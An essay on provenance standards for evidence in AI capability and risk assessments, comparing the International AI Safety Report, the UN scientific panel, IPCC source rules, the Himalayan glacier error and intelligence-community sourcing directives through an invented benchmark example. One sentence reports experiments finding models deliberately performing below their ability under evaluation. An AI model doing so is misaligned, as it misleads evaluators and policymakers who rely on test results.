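# Provenance standards for evidence in AI capability and risk assessments

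## What provenance means in an assessment of AI

Provenance is the record of who produced a claim, how, when, and with whose money, and of who passed it on. Archivists and art dealers have long used the word for the chain of owners behind a document or a painting. In computing, *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a note for the body that sets the web's technical standards, defines it as information about the "entities, activities, and people" that produced a piece of data, which readers can use to judge how far to trust the data. Assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) need such a record because the people who write them have usually not seen the experiments they rely on.

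An expert assessment is a report for decision-makers in which appointed experts judge the existing evidence on a question. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, and describe it as a synthesis of existing research. Another is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a 40-member panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025. Both groups aim to inform policy without prescribing it.

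An assessor has only the published account of an experiment, while the researcher who ran it can go back to the logs when somebody doubts the result. The assessor's skill lies in comparing accounts, noticing where they conflict and judging how sure anyone can be.

Outside specialists read early drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations then read a consolidated draft, as did senior advisers and representatives of civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These reviews should catch misquotation and lopsided judgement. But the process Bengio and colleagues describe has no step in which anyone reruns a source's experiments, so an error in those experiments can go undetected.

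### One claim from measurement to citation

An invented case shows how that happens. A company, Halden, has built a model that repairs software. Its engineers test the model on a benchmark, a standardised set of tasks for comparing AI systems, which in this case contains 212 software faults. They run the model in a harness, which is the set of instructions, tools, memory and limits on time and attempts that apply during the test. The test environment crashes on 12 faults, and the engineers drop those. The model gets five attempts at each of the other 200, and a fault counts as repaired if any attempt works. The model repairs 124 of them, or 62%, but only 82, or 41%, on the first attempt. If the engineers had counted the crashed tasks as failures, the headline figure would have been 58%.

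All three numbers are legitimate. Details can be lost at this stage if nobody writes them down, such as the exact version of the model, the earlier runs with a worse harness, and the reason for dropping the 12.

Two weeks later Halden publishes a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and reports its own tests of it (some developers call this a model card). Halden reports the 62% and notes the five attempts, but leaves out the 41%, the dropped tasks and any statement of sampling error. With 200 tasks, a conventional 95% interval for the 62% runs from about 55% to 69%. The 62% is a first-party result, meaning that the developer of the tested model reported it. If a university or a government institute had run the test and reported the score, it would be a third-party result, though such testers may still depend on the developer for access or money.

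A newspaper picks up the press release and runs the headline "AI now fixes most software bugs, study finds". The headline omits the five attempts and the fact that somebody selected these 200 particular faults, and it replaces Halden's name with "study". An institute writing about programmers' jobs then cites the newspaper. Its footnote gives the date of the article, not the date of the test, and Halden's name appears nowhere.

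A year later, an expert assessment states that AI agents can repair most routine software faults, citing the institute and the newspaper. No one in the chain lied, but a reader sees two sources in agreement when there was only one measurement, made by the seller, Halden. Halden has since withdrawn the model, so nobody can repeat the test.

Real assessments contain milder versions of this. The United Nations panel states as fact that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, citing a February 2023 Reuters story whose headline ends "Analyst note". The figure may well be right, but a reader of the panel's sentence cannot tell that it passed through an analyst and a news agency, or what data the analyst had.

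The same reference list has two entries for one piece of work by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. One is a March 2025 post under METR's name, and the other is a 2026 conference paper under its authors' names, with a slightly different title. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also appears twice, once from its own website and once from a preprint server. The panel cites these entries in different places and does not claim that they corroborate each other, but anyone who measured support by counting references would count each work twice.

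The two assessments are not independent of each other either. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the panel and advised on the report. When the panel writes that assurance of safety rests largely on developers' goodwill, it cites the *International AI Safety Report*, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be.

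### Kinds of source and the checks behind them

How much a claim is checked before publication depends a good deal on the kind of document it appears in. The table shows what is normal for each kind, though individual publishers do better or worse.

| Kind of source | Who normally checks it before publication | What usually stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | An editor and, typically, two or more researchers from outside the project | The raw data and the runs themselves; reviewers read the manuscript and seldom repeat the work |
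| Preprint: a research paper made public before peer review, or without it | The preprint server's moderators, who screen for topic and form | Methods and conclusions |
| System card | The developer's own staff, sometimes with outside testers whom the developer invites | The choice of tests, and what the developer left out |
| Institute report | Colleagues, and outside readers whom the institute picks | Varies widely; readers often cannot find out who reviewed it |
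| Press release | The issuer's communications and legal staff | The method, which is often missing altogether |
| Vendor study: research that a company runs or pays for about something it sells | The company, and any research firm it hires | Who took part, how the questions ran, results that never came out |
| News report resting on unnamed sources | A reporter and an editor, who may know the sources and look for a second one | The sources' access and motives, which readers cannot judge |

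Peer review and ownership are separate. A company's researchers can publish first-party work in a peer-reviewed journal, and an academic can post an unreviewed preprint in which no company has a stake.

Librarians call much of this material grey literature. *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature* (Schöpfel, 2011) traces the most common definition to a 1997 conference, from which it takes the name "Luxembourg definition". This definition covers what government, academia, business and industry produce, in print or electronic form, outside the control of commercial publishers. A 2004 postscript added that publishing is not the main activity of the producing body. System cards, press releases and institute reports clearly qualify. A newspaper story does not, even when it rests on a single unnamed person, because publishing is a newspaper's business. "Grey" describes how a document reached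 the public and does not indicate its quality.

### Why AI assessments lean on unreviewed and company sources

An assessor who used only journals would often have plenty to read in medicine, but she would have very little on the newest AI systems. Of the first 40 entries in the United Nations panel's reference list, 11 point to a preprint server and seven more to documents or web pages that AI companies issued.

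One reason is that AI systems improve quickly. The panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If that trend holds, a paper that spends a year in review comes out when the newest systems can handle tasks roughly three to eight times as long as those it describes. Benchmark scores have also risen quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI models, the top score went from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Even an assessment that accepts unreviewed work is somewhat out of date when it is published. Bengio and colleagues' report appeared in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025.

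The other reason is that developers hold the data. They know what they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Bengio and colleagues accept that there are legitimate reasons for withholding information, such as intellectual property and security, but add that doing so can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders cannot easily recreate what developers withhold, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The most capable systems may also be running only inside the companies. The United Nations panel observes that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety testing methods, and that government experts mainly receive the testing data that developers choose to share.

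Universities now build few of the AI systems being assessed. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and academia produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, which makes it harder to reproduce results or check safety claims.

That figure comes from a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation whose staff select "notable" models by hand, using criteria such as technical advance, historical significance and citations. Stanford HAI took a snapshot of the list on 12 February 2026 and warns that it is not a census. The United Nations panel cites the *AI Index* for a share of 91% but leaves out the warning. The omission is harmless because nobody's view of the industry will depend on it.

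The panel also cites the same *AI Index* when it credits institutions in the United States with 59 notable models in 2025 and those in China with 35, but the *AI Index* chapter on research and development gives 50 and 30. Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list, so a later snapshot could explain the difference, but so could an error. The reference alone is not enough to tell which.

### The evidence dilemma

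AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and trace it to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers have but outsiders lack. They argue that competitive pressure and slow institutions would cause problems even if the evidence were good.

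These two causes call for different remedies. Nobody can yet reliably predict from tests before release how a model will behave in use, and only research and time will close that gap. But a disclosure rule might bring out information that a developer already has, while waiting will not. So part of the dilemma results from choices that companies and governments can change.

A claim can easily shift even inside one organisation. In its *Preliminary Report*, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that it might be too late to decide "by the time the evidence exists". The report's web page has "by the time the evidence is clear" instead. Evidence can exist for years before it is clear, so a government that reads the web page has more reason to act on early, disputed findings than one that reads the report literally.

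An assessor faces the dilemma when deciding which sources to admit, and rules for admitting them are one answer to it. If she accepts only peer-reviewed work, she has to wait for it, but if she accepts everything, she may give ministers a press release presented as science. A good record of provenance makes the choice somewhat easier, because she can use an early company result and tell her readers exactly what it is.

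### Who says it, how they measured it, and whether it is true

People often confuse these three questions, usually by treating the answer to the first as the answer to the last. Halden has an interest in a high score, but its 62% is correct for five attempts on those 200 faults. Suppose a university group with no stake in the company tests the same model with a bare harness and a single attempt, gets 30%, and concludes that the model cannot repair most of the faults. If customers routinely let the model try five times with good tools, the group is wrong about what the model does for them.

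Many measurement errors don't depend on who runs the test, so an independent tester who uses a flawed benchmark gets the same flawed result as everyone else. Bengio and colleagues point out that many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure. On multiple-choice tests, for instance, models can find the right answer by shortcuts, which inflates their scores. Experiments have also found models performing below their real ability under evaluation.

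It is not always clear which findings a developer has an interest in reporting. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Readers may find this admission more credible because it seems to go against the developers' interests. But it may also serve those interests, because it suggests that the models are capable.

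An assessor should therefore use the source's identity to decide what to check. Halden wanted a high number, so the assessor should examine the choices that could have raised it, which are the number of attempts, the dropped tasks and the harness. If the system card and the logs let her check these, she may find that the 62% is sound but narrow in meaning. If she has only the newspaper story, the claim may still be true, but she can't verify it.

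## Which sources an assessment may use

An assessor reading Halden's system card has to decide whether she may cite it. Assessment bodies have used three rules. Under exclusion, assessors cite only peer-reviewed work. Under justification, they may cite unreviewed work if they check it themselves and can defend the choice. Under marking, they cite it with a label identifying the type of source.

Exclusion is the easiest rule to apply, because it only requires checking whether a journal has accepted a paper. Bert Bolin, the first chairman of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, attached great importance to this rule for the IPCC's first report in 1990. Exclusion also keeps the reading manageable. *Peer Review* (2022), a chapter by one of the 234 lead authors of the IPCC's latest volume on physical climate science, mentions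 reviewers who put forward blogs and self-published "audits" as evidence. Without journals to filter such material, the volume's authors could have faced an almost unlimited amount of it. But exclusion leaves authors with nothing to cite on questions that journals have not yet covered.

Justification fills those gaps, but it takes a lot of work. The climate volume cites more than 14,000 publications, or about 60 for each lead author to check if they were split equally. The authors also had to answer some 78,000 review comments. The rule protects readers only if the authors check the publications, and readers of the finished report cannot easily tell whether they did.

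Marking takes the least work, since the author only adds a symbol. But it leaves readers to judge the source, and they usually know less about it than the author does. The label also describes the cited document, which may not be where the claim originated. The table applies each rule to the Halden example. There, "marking" means labeling a source's ties to an AI company, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) does.

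| Document | Exclusion | Justification | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden's system card | Out | In, if the authors check the method | In, with a label |
| Newspaper story based on the press release | Out | Normally out under the IPCC's version | In, without a label |
| Institute report that cites the newspaper | Out, unless peer-reviewed | In, if the authors trace the figure | In, without a label |

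Marking therefore warns readers only about the system card, the most informative of the three documents.

### How the IPCC admits a source

The IPCC now decides whether an assessment may use a source based on the justification for using it. The rules are in Annex 2 of Appendix A to the principles governing IPCC work (IPCC, 2013), and an IPCC fact sheet revised in January 2024 still refers readers to that annex.

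IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed literature "if available". Where it is lacking, they may use conference proceedings or reports from governments, industry, research institutions and international organisations. The IPCC allows this because much of the information about how companies cut emissions or adapt to a warmer climate appears outside journals.

Authors may not use blogs, social networking sites, broadcast media or personal communications of scientific results, such as a figure emailed by a colleague. Newspapers and magazines are "in general" not valid sources of scientific information, which allows for exceptions.

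For everything else, each chapter team must review a source's quality and validity before using it. The annex contains no test for this, but a footnote refers authors to eight questions in the IPCC's *Notes on the Informal Task Group on Procedures* (2010). They cover who issued the document, what it adds, whether a peer-reviewed source has the same information, and whether other evidence agrees with it. They also cover the writers' qualifications, any review the document went through, who paid for it and with what agenda, and why it did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal. That last question can help identify a weak document in climate science, but it is less useful in AI, where good researchers also often publish outside journals.

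Reviewers need to be able to read the sources an assessment uses. If a source is neither publicly nor commercially available, the author must send the full reference and a copy to the technical support unit, the staff who assist each working group. The working group's co-chairs then provide the copy to any reviewer who asks, and the IPCC's secretariat keeps it after publication in case someone alleges an error. A source in a language other than English needs an English summary.

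Sources must also meet cut-off dates. Under the 2010 guidance, authors could cite a paper in the first or second draft once its writers had submitted it to a journal and the support unit had a copy. For the final draft, the journal had to have accepted the paper, and the authors had to prove this with an editor's letter, a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a notice on the journal's website. Otherwise, they had to delete the citation and any statement that relied on it alone. After the second draft went out for review, they could add sources only for statements that already had one. This kept new findings from entering the report after the last expert review. For the Sixth Assessment Report, the deadline for journal acceptance fell about one to three months before the authors completed the final draft.

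### The glacier error

The IPCC tightened these rules after a mistake in its 2007 assessment, which rated the probability of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" as "very high". On 18 January 2010, the IPCC announced that it would look into the claim (Hood, 2010).

The date 2035 may have come from miswriting 2350. According to The Conversation's *Two-thirds of glacier ice in the Himalayas will be lost by 2100*, the original work predicted that glaciers worldwide would shrink by 80% by 2350. The Independent attributes that work to a scientist named Kotlyakov and quotes a garbled version, in which the area of ice falls from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. That is also a fall of 80%, which makes the mistake plausible.

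The environment journalist Fred Pearce read a story containing these claims, contacted the Indian glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain and wrote an article that *New Scientist* published in 1999. Accounts of Hasnain's role conflict. According to The Independent, Pearce was satisfied that the story had not misquoted Hasnain, who later told him that the claim was "speculative". The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?* reports that Hasnain denied ever putting forward such a date.

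In 2005 the environmental group WWF repeated the date in a report. WWF credited it to a working group of the International Commission for Snow and Ice, but according to an account on the website Countercurrents, the working group's report contains nothing like the sentence WWF quoted. The IPCC relied on WWF, and its sentence is close to WWF's but adds "and perhaps sooner".

Nobody challenged the date during the IPCC's review. In November 2009, while a group of scientists were discussing a new study of the glaciers, Graham Cogley, a geographer at Trent University, looked up the sources. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) uses Cogley's account to explain what went wrong. The IPCC already required its authors to scrutinise grey literature, but they had not done so in this case.

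The United Nations Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The council reported on 30 August 2010. According to *Peer Review*, it considered the existing review process essentially sound, but noted that reviewers had sent more than 90,000 comments on the 2007 assessment, over twice as many as before, and that authors short of time might neglect some of them.

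IISD (2012), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, dates the decision to strengthen the rules on literature to an IPCC meeting in Kampala in November 2011. Compared with the annex as the IPCC quoted it in 2010, the 2013 text strengthens justification but gives up a modest form of marking. The IPCC used to "request" that authors assess unreviewed sources critically. It now requires them to assess every source critically, including peer-reviewed ones, and has added a list of excluded media. But authors no longer have to name one or two people who can answer questions about an unreviewed source, and the reference list no longer has to state that a source is unpublished.

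The list of excluded media probably would not have kept the glacier date out of the IPCC's assessment, because the IPCC cited WWF, not *New Scientist*, and reports by international organisations still qualify. Excluding those reports too would not fully solve the problem, because the date also appeared in scientific papers, which later authors could cite. An author who looked for WWF's quotation in the working group's report would probably have caught the error. A specialist reader might also have caught it, and in 2010 the IPCC asked a glacier expert to read every passage on glaciers in a draft special report.

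Halden's 62% figure could enter an assessment in the same way. The institute has the same place in the chain as WWF, and a ban on newspapers would not prevent this.

### What the AI assessments do

In the introduction to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe their material as "a broad range of scientific, technical, and socioeconomic evidence" published before December 2025, but they give no test that a source must pass. The 2024 interim edition had a slightly more explicit standard. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) notes that its writers used only published sources they considered "high-quality" and told readers that some had not been peer reviewed. The interim edition's writers had no way to use classified or proprietary data or to receive views from the public.

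Under both this cut-off and the IPCC's, the latest admissible evidence is only a few months older than the text. But the IPCC counts from a journal's acceptance, which comes after months of review, while a preprint counts as published on the day its authors post it. The February 2026 report could therefore include a result from November 2025, which an IPCC author could not have used until a journal accepted it.

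Excluding sources with company ties would have seriously weakened the report by Bengio and colleagues. It lists twelve language systems as examples of general-purpose AI, and the references for eleven of them carry the label for company ties. For most of these systems, the developer's own document is the main description that exists. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the evidence is uneven. They have robust empirical evidence about harms from AI-generated media and about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but for some other risks they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. A rule that required the same type of source for every risk would leave some risks out.

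Bengio and colleagues' draft also gets a looser review than IPCC drafts do. IPCC authors must respond to every comment, and the drafts, comments and responses all become public. Bengio and colleagues consider the feedback and use it "where appropriate". Their outside readers included people from 18 companies, who can correct mistakes about their own products but also have a stake in how the report describes them.

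The United Nations panel tells readers even less about how it chose its sources. Its members write that their report reflects "the best available evidence at the time of publication" and that they had full discretion over its content. They also promise to evaluate data without leaning towards optimism or pessimism. These are statements of intent, and an author could not use them to decide whether to cite a press release. The table of contents lists no chapter on method. The panel cites a Reuters story for ChatGPT's 100 million users, a source that the IPCC's annex would not normally allow. The panel may have had a good reason to use the story, but readers have no rule for judging that choice.

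Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* on 8 July 2026. They note that the panel warns about developers assessing the safety of their own systems, but argue that its own claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores and the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. They accept that such evidence may have a place, but want the panel to explain how it corrects for the source's interest in the results.

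Tucker and colleagues somewhat overstate the panel's reliance on company evidence. The doubling time seems to come from METR, which does not sell the models it measures, so it counts as company evidence only on a broad reading of "developer-adjacent". Seven of the panel's first 40 references are company documents, which is a substantial minority, and some of the preprints may also have company authors. The panel can consistently warn about a type of evidence and still use it if nothing better exists. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel should have explained how it handled the problem.

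Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to publish its method for assessing evidence, its threshold for declaring a consensus, the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback. The panel's members call their report preliminary and plan updates and thematic briefs during the year, so they could still add such a statement. It would be a small change compared with Tucker and colleagues' other proposals, such as a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding.

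The critics and their publisher disclose connections of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the United Nations advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's funders. Any bias from these ties would probably favour the panel.

### Testing the preference for peer review

Pouget and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. They argue that scientific rigour calls for emphasising peer-reviewed research, but that doing so excludes the most current information, which leading AI companies hold privately. They add that the field moves so fast that researchers often publish rigorous, important work outside peer review.

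These two points lead to different remedies. An assessment can admit preprints if good work appears in that form, but no rule on admission can bring in a test result that a company has never released. One possible route is the IPCC's procedure for unpublished sources, under which the company would hand over the document and any reviewer could ask for a copy. This would be hard to use for the *International AI Safety Report*, because its reviewers include several leading developers and a company that submitted unpublished results would be showing them to its competitors. The report's organisers could limit access to a few trusted readers, but then most reviewers would have to accept the evidence without seeing it.

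Pouget and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest, legal concerns and competition could affect which data a company shares, and that assessors who cannot rely on peer review will have to vet their sources rigorously themselves. These warnings are a reason for assessors to justify the sources they use rather than trust companies, even though justification takes work.

A second objection to the preference is that academic papers may describe outdated systems. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure how outdated. They searched OpenAlex, an index of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention large language models or well-known examples of them, and collected 112,303 records. A DeepSeek model then read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine,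 law and education, and reported a numerical result. Gringras and Salahshoor coded a sample by hand to check the DeepSeek model's classifications.

The study compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. For each paper, the gap was the score of the best model available to the public at the time of the test minus the score of the highest-scoring model the paper tested.

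Among the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be calculated, the median paper trailed the best available model by 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from the same company. The gap also widened by about four points with each year of publication.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave the date of the test. For the rest, they generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. If they assume a year instead, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with a score, it is 3.52. Perhaps researchers who report dates are also more careful to test recent models, or perhaps 180 days is too short. Papers that mention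 only "ChatGPT" add to the uncertainty, because the main analysis treats them all as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead chose a version according to the date, the overall median fell to 9.01.

The date of publication matters more to an assessor than the date of the test, because she wants to know how old a result is when she can first read it. When Gringras and Salahshoor assume no delay between test and publication, the median gap is 14.84 points. For most papers, this assumption amounts to comparing the models tested with the best model available on the day of publication.

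An old result does little harm if readers know what it describes, but often they can't tell. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general rather than the model tested. Many newer models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through intermediate steps before answering, and it can change their scores a lot. Of the papers on such models, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclose whether the mode was on. Gringras and Salahshoor give the hypothetical example of a medical team that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without tools or web search, and concludes in its abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A journalist or a ministry could repeat that conclusion without learning which model was tested.

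This doesn't prove the papers wrong, since Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests with newer models. They had also expected papers with negative conclusions to have larger gaps than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference. An assessor therefore has to look at each paper rather than dismiss every unfavourable finding about AI on the grounds that it comes from an old model.

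The audit doesn't show that peer review causes the delay either. The sample mixes journal articles with preprints, and Gringras and Salahshoor state that their design cannot identify the effect of review. The cost of the newest models may also contribute to the delay. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, which found that 50.9% of 159 medical papers in top-ranked journals gave the date on which the researchers had queried the model, against 18.4% in the larger and more mixed sample. The populations differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with demanding editors getting more detail out of authors. *Frontier Lag* is itself a preprint, so an assessment that excluded unreviewed work could not cite it on the weaknesses of the academic literature.

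The preference for peer review makes sense for questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether a method of measuring bias is sound. It works poorly for questions about what the newest systems can do. For those, a recent system card that fully describes the test settings may be more useful than a reviewed paper about a model two generations old, provided the assessor treats the card as a company's claim about its own product.

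Gringras and Salahshoor propose that every paper should state the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and the level of capability its conclusions are meant to cover. They estimate that this takes about two sentences. Assessors could ask for the same information before admitting any test result, whether or not a journal has reviewed it. Nearly four in five of the full texts on reasoning models don't state whether reasoning was on, so assessors could not simply reject every paper that falls short. But they could write "GPT-4, in tests from 2024" where the abstract has "AI", and tell readers which settings the researchers left out.

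## How the origin of a claim is recorded and corrected

An assessor who decides to cite Halden's system card still has to record where the 62% came from. An ordinary reference gives an author, title, date and link, which is enough to find the document. It doesn't show who ran the test, which version of the model they tested, or whether the assessor took the figure from the system card itself or from a newspaper. The record also has to remain usable if Halden edits the card or withdraws the model, because someone will then have to work out which published sentences relied on the card.

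### Eight fields for a source record

A record that covers the usual failures needs eight fields. The originator is whoever first published the claim, and the measurer is whoever ran the test. For Halden's figure they are the same, but they differ when a company hires a laboratory to test its model and then reports the score itself. The funder may be different from both. The model version should include settings such as whether reasoning was on, and the test version should include the harness, the number of attempts and any tasks the testers left out. The date field needs one entry for the test and another for the document that reports it, since the test can be a year older. An archived copy preserves the text the assessor saw. The last field states whether she read the original or relied on someone else's account of it.

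That last field takes almost no effort to fill in, and it might have kept the glacier date out of the IPCC report. To fill it in, an IPCC author would have had to either open the report that WWF claimed to be quoting or record that nobody had done so.

Officials who read US intelligence reports usually cannot check the sources either. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, has had rules on sourcing since at least 2007. It replaced them with *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206), which the Federation of American Scientists dates to 22 January 2015. The table compares the eight fields with that directive.

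| Field | Entry for Halden's 62% | Nearest requirement in Directive 206 |
|---|---|---|
| Originator | Halden, in its system card | Every citation must name the originator, author, producer or owner |
| Measurer | Halden's engineers | No separate field |
| Funder | Halden | No separate field, though an analyst may describe motive and bias |
| Model version | The exact release, with its settings | None |
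| Test version | 200 of the benchmark's 212 faults, five attempts each, Halden's harness | None, though an analyst may describe technical aspects of collection |
| Date | Date of the test and date of the card | Publication date, plus a note if the information is much older |
| Archived copy | A saved file of the card, with the date of saving | A record of any source that may change or vanish, for at least a year |
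| Original read? | "Read the card, did not see the logs" | No statement, but the analyst should cite the most original usable source |

Filling in the form can itself expose gaps. Halden's card doesn't mention the 12 dropped tasks, but an assessor who looks up the benchmark to complete the test-version field will find that it contains 212 faults and wonder why the card covers fewer.

The most useful idea in Directive 206 is the source descriptor, a brief account of whatever affects the quality or credibility of one source. ODNI suggests that analysts consider accuracy, completeness, age, possible deception, and the source's access to the facts, motivation, bias and expertise. When an analyst names a source in the text, the descriptor should appear there too, so that an official who skips the endnotes still sees it. For Halden, the descriptor might read: "Developer's own test, five attempts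 per fault, no sampling error given; the company sells the model."

ODNI also strongly encourages analysts to add a summary of the sources as a whole, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which ones the key judgments depend on, and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. The United Nations panel would probably have noticed that two of its references were the same METR study if it had written such a summary.

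The directive would need changes before an AI assessment could adopt it. Its list of factors is only a suggestion, so two analysts can describe the same source quite differently. ODNI also strips the sourcing information from products before releasing them to the public. AI assessors would have to publish their descriptors, including unflattering ones about companies whose staff review the draft.

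In December 2024, ODNI issued another standard for citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that it covers AI-generated material and replaces a 2017 document that was never public. According to a summary by Pangea Research, analysts must disclose when a data provider is not the original source, and state who created the data and what the provider changed. Under that rule, the institute in the Halden example could not have cited only the newspaper.

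### The asterisk in the International AI Safety Report

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside "industry-affiliated references". These are papers "published by a for-profit AI company" and papers for which "more than half of the authors are affiliated with such a company". The asterisk also follows the reference number in the text, so readers see it without turning to the reference list.

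Of the first 50 references, 33 (66%) have the asterisk. That share is a poor guide to the rest of the list because the first 39 references are for a table of example AI systems, where the developer's own document is often the obvious source. Of those 39, 31 have the asterisk, compared with two of the next 11, which mostly support an explanation of how neural networks work.

The list does not always follow the definition. References 26, 27 and 43 have no asterisk, although Google researchers wrote most of 26 and 43, and 27 came from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Reference 26 describes PaLM-E, a model for controlling robots. Reference 27 describes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules. Reference 43 is "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current language models.

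Reference 42, a 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature*, is a harder case. Yann LeCun worked at Facebook and Geoffrey Hinton at Google when they wrote it with Yoshua Bengio, though both also held university posts. Two of three authors is more than half, so on a literal reading the review should have an asterisk, but few people would think of it as a company document.

Reference 36 has the opposite problem. It has an asterisk, although it is unlikely that most of its authors were from for-profit companies. It describes OpenScholar, which summarises scientific papers and came mainly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit.

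The four papers without an asterisk appeared in a journal or conference proceedings, while the cited version of OpenScholar is a preprint. Perhaps whoever placed the asterisks checked authors' employers only for preprints, believing that peer review resolves the conflict of interest. That would explain the four omissions, but not OpenScholar. The published definition has no exception for peer-reviewed work, so a reader who trusts it will assume that most of AlphaFold 3's authors worked outside the industry.

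Even if applied perfectly, the definition would miss much company involvement. Reference 30 describes Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and its authors include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. One company author among many does not trigger the asterisk, however senior he is. Company funding does not trigger it either. Suppose Halden pays a university laboratory to test its model, provides early access and keeps the right to read the paper before publication. The paper would have no asterisk, because academics wrote it and Halden did not publish it.

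The same asterisk also marks very different kinds of documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 has one, and so does the home page of Manus, a company that sells an AI agent. Readers can tell from the asterisk that both come from industry, but not that one is a technical report and the other is marketing.

The asterisk also doesn't show whether a reference is wrong. In the table of example systems, Bengio and colleagues cite three references for The AI Scientist-v2, a system that automates research, and all three have correct asterisks. The first reference is the right paper, but the other two are product pages for different systems, Google DeepMind's Project Mariner and Manus, so two entries are probably missing from the table.

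Most of this would be fairly easy to fix. The acknowledgements thank a named person for help with quality control and formatting of citations, so someone already goes through the list. That person could replace the asterisk with separate letters for a company publisher, any company author and company funding. Access agreements would be harder to mark, because papers do not always disclose them.

### Tracing the task-length claim

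The United Nations panel's executive summary cites "one study", without a reference number, for the finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The source is almost certainly METR, whose work on this question is in the panel's reference list, but a reader of the summary would have to know that already.

METR starts with people. It times skilled programmers on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The curve has roughly this form:

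$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, *p(t)* is the model's chance of completing it, and *β* controls how steeply the chance falls. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, which METR calls the model's 50% time horizon. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where steady doubling makes a straight line, and calculates the doubling time from the slope.

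The estimated growth rate depends on the trend line's start date. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) estimated that the length of tasks that models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR repeated the analysis with an updated set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and gave results for three periods. The last column of the table shows how much longer the tasks would become in a year at each rate.

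| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |

The panel's "seven" matches the first row, and its "four" probably comes from the third. But *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) also gives a figure that rounds to four, 4.2 months, for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The panel's sentence does not show which of the two measurements "four" refers to.

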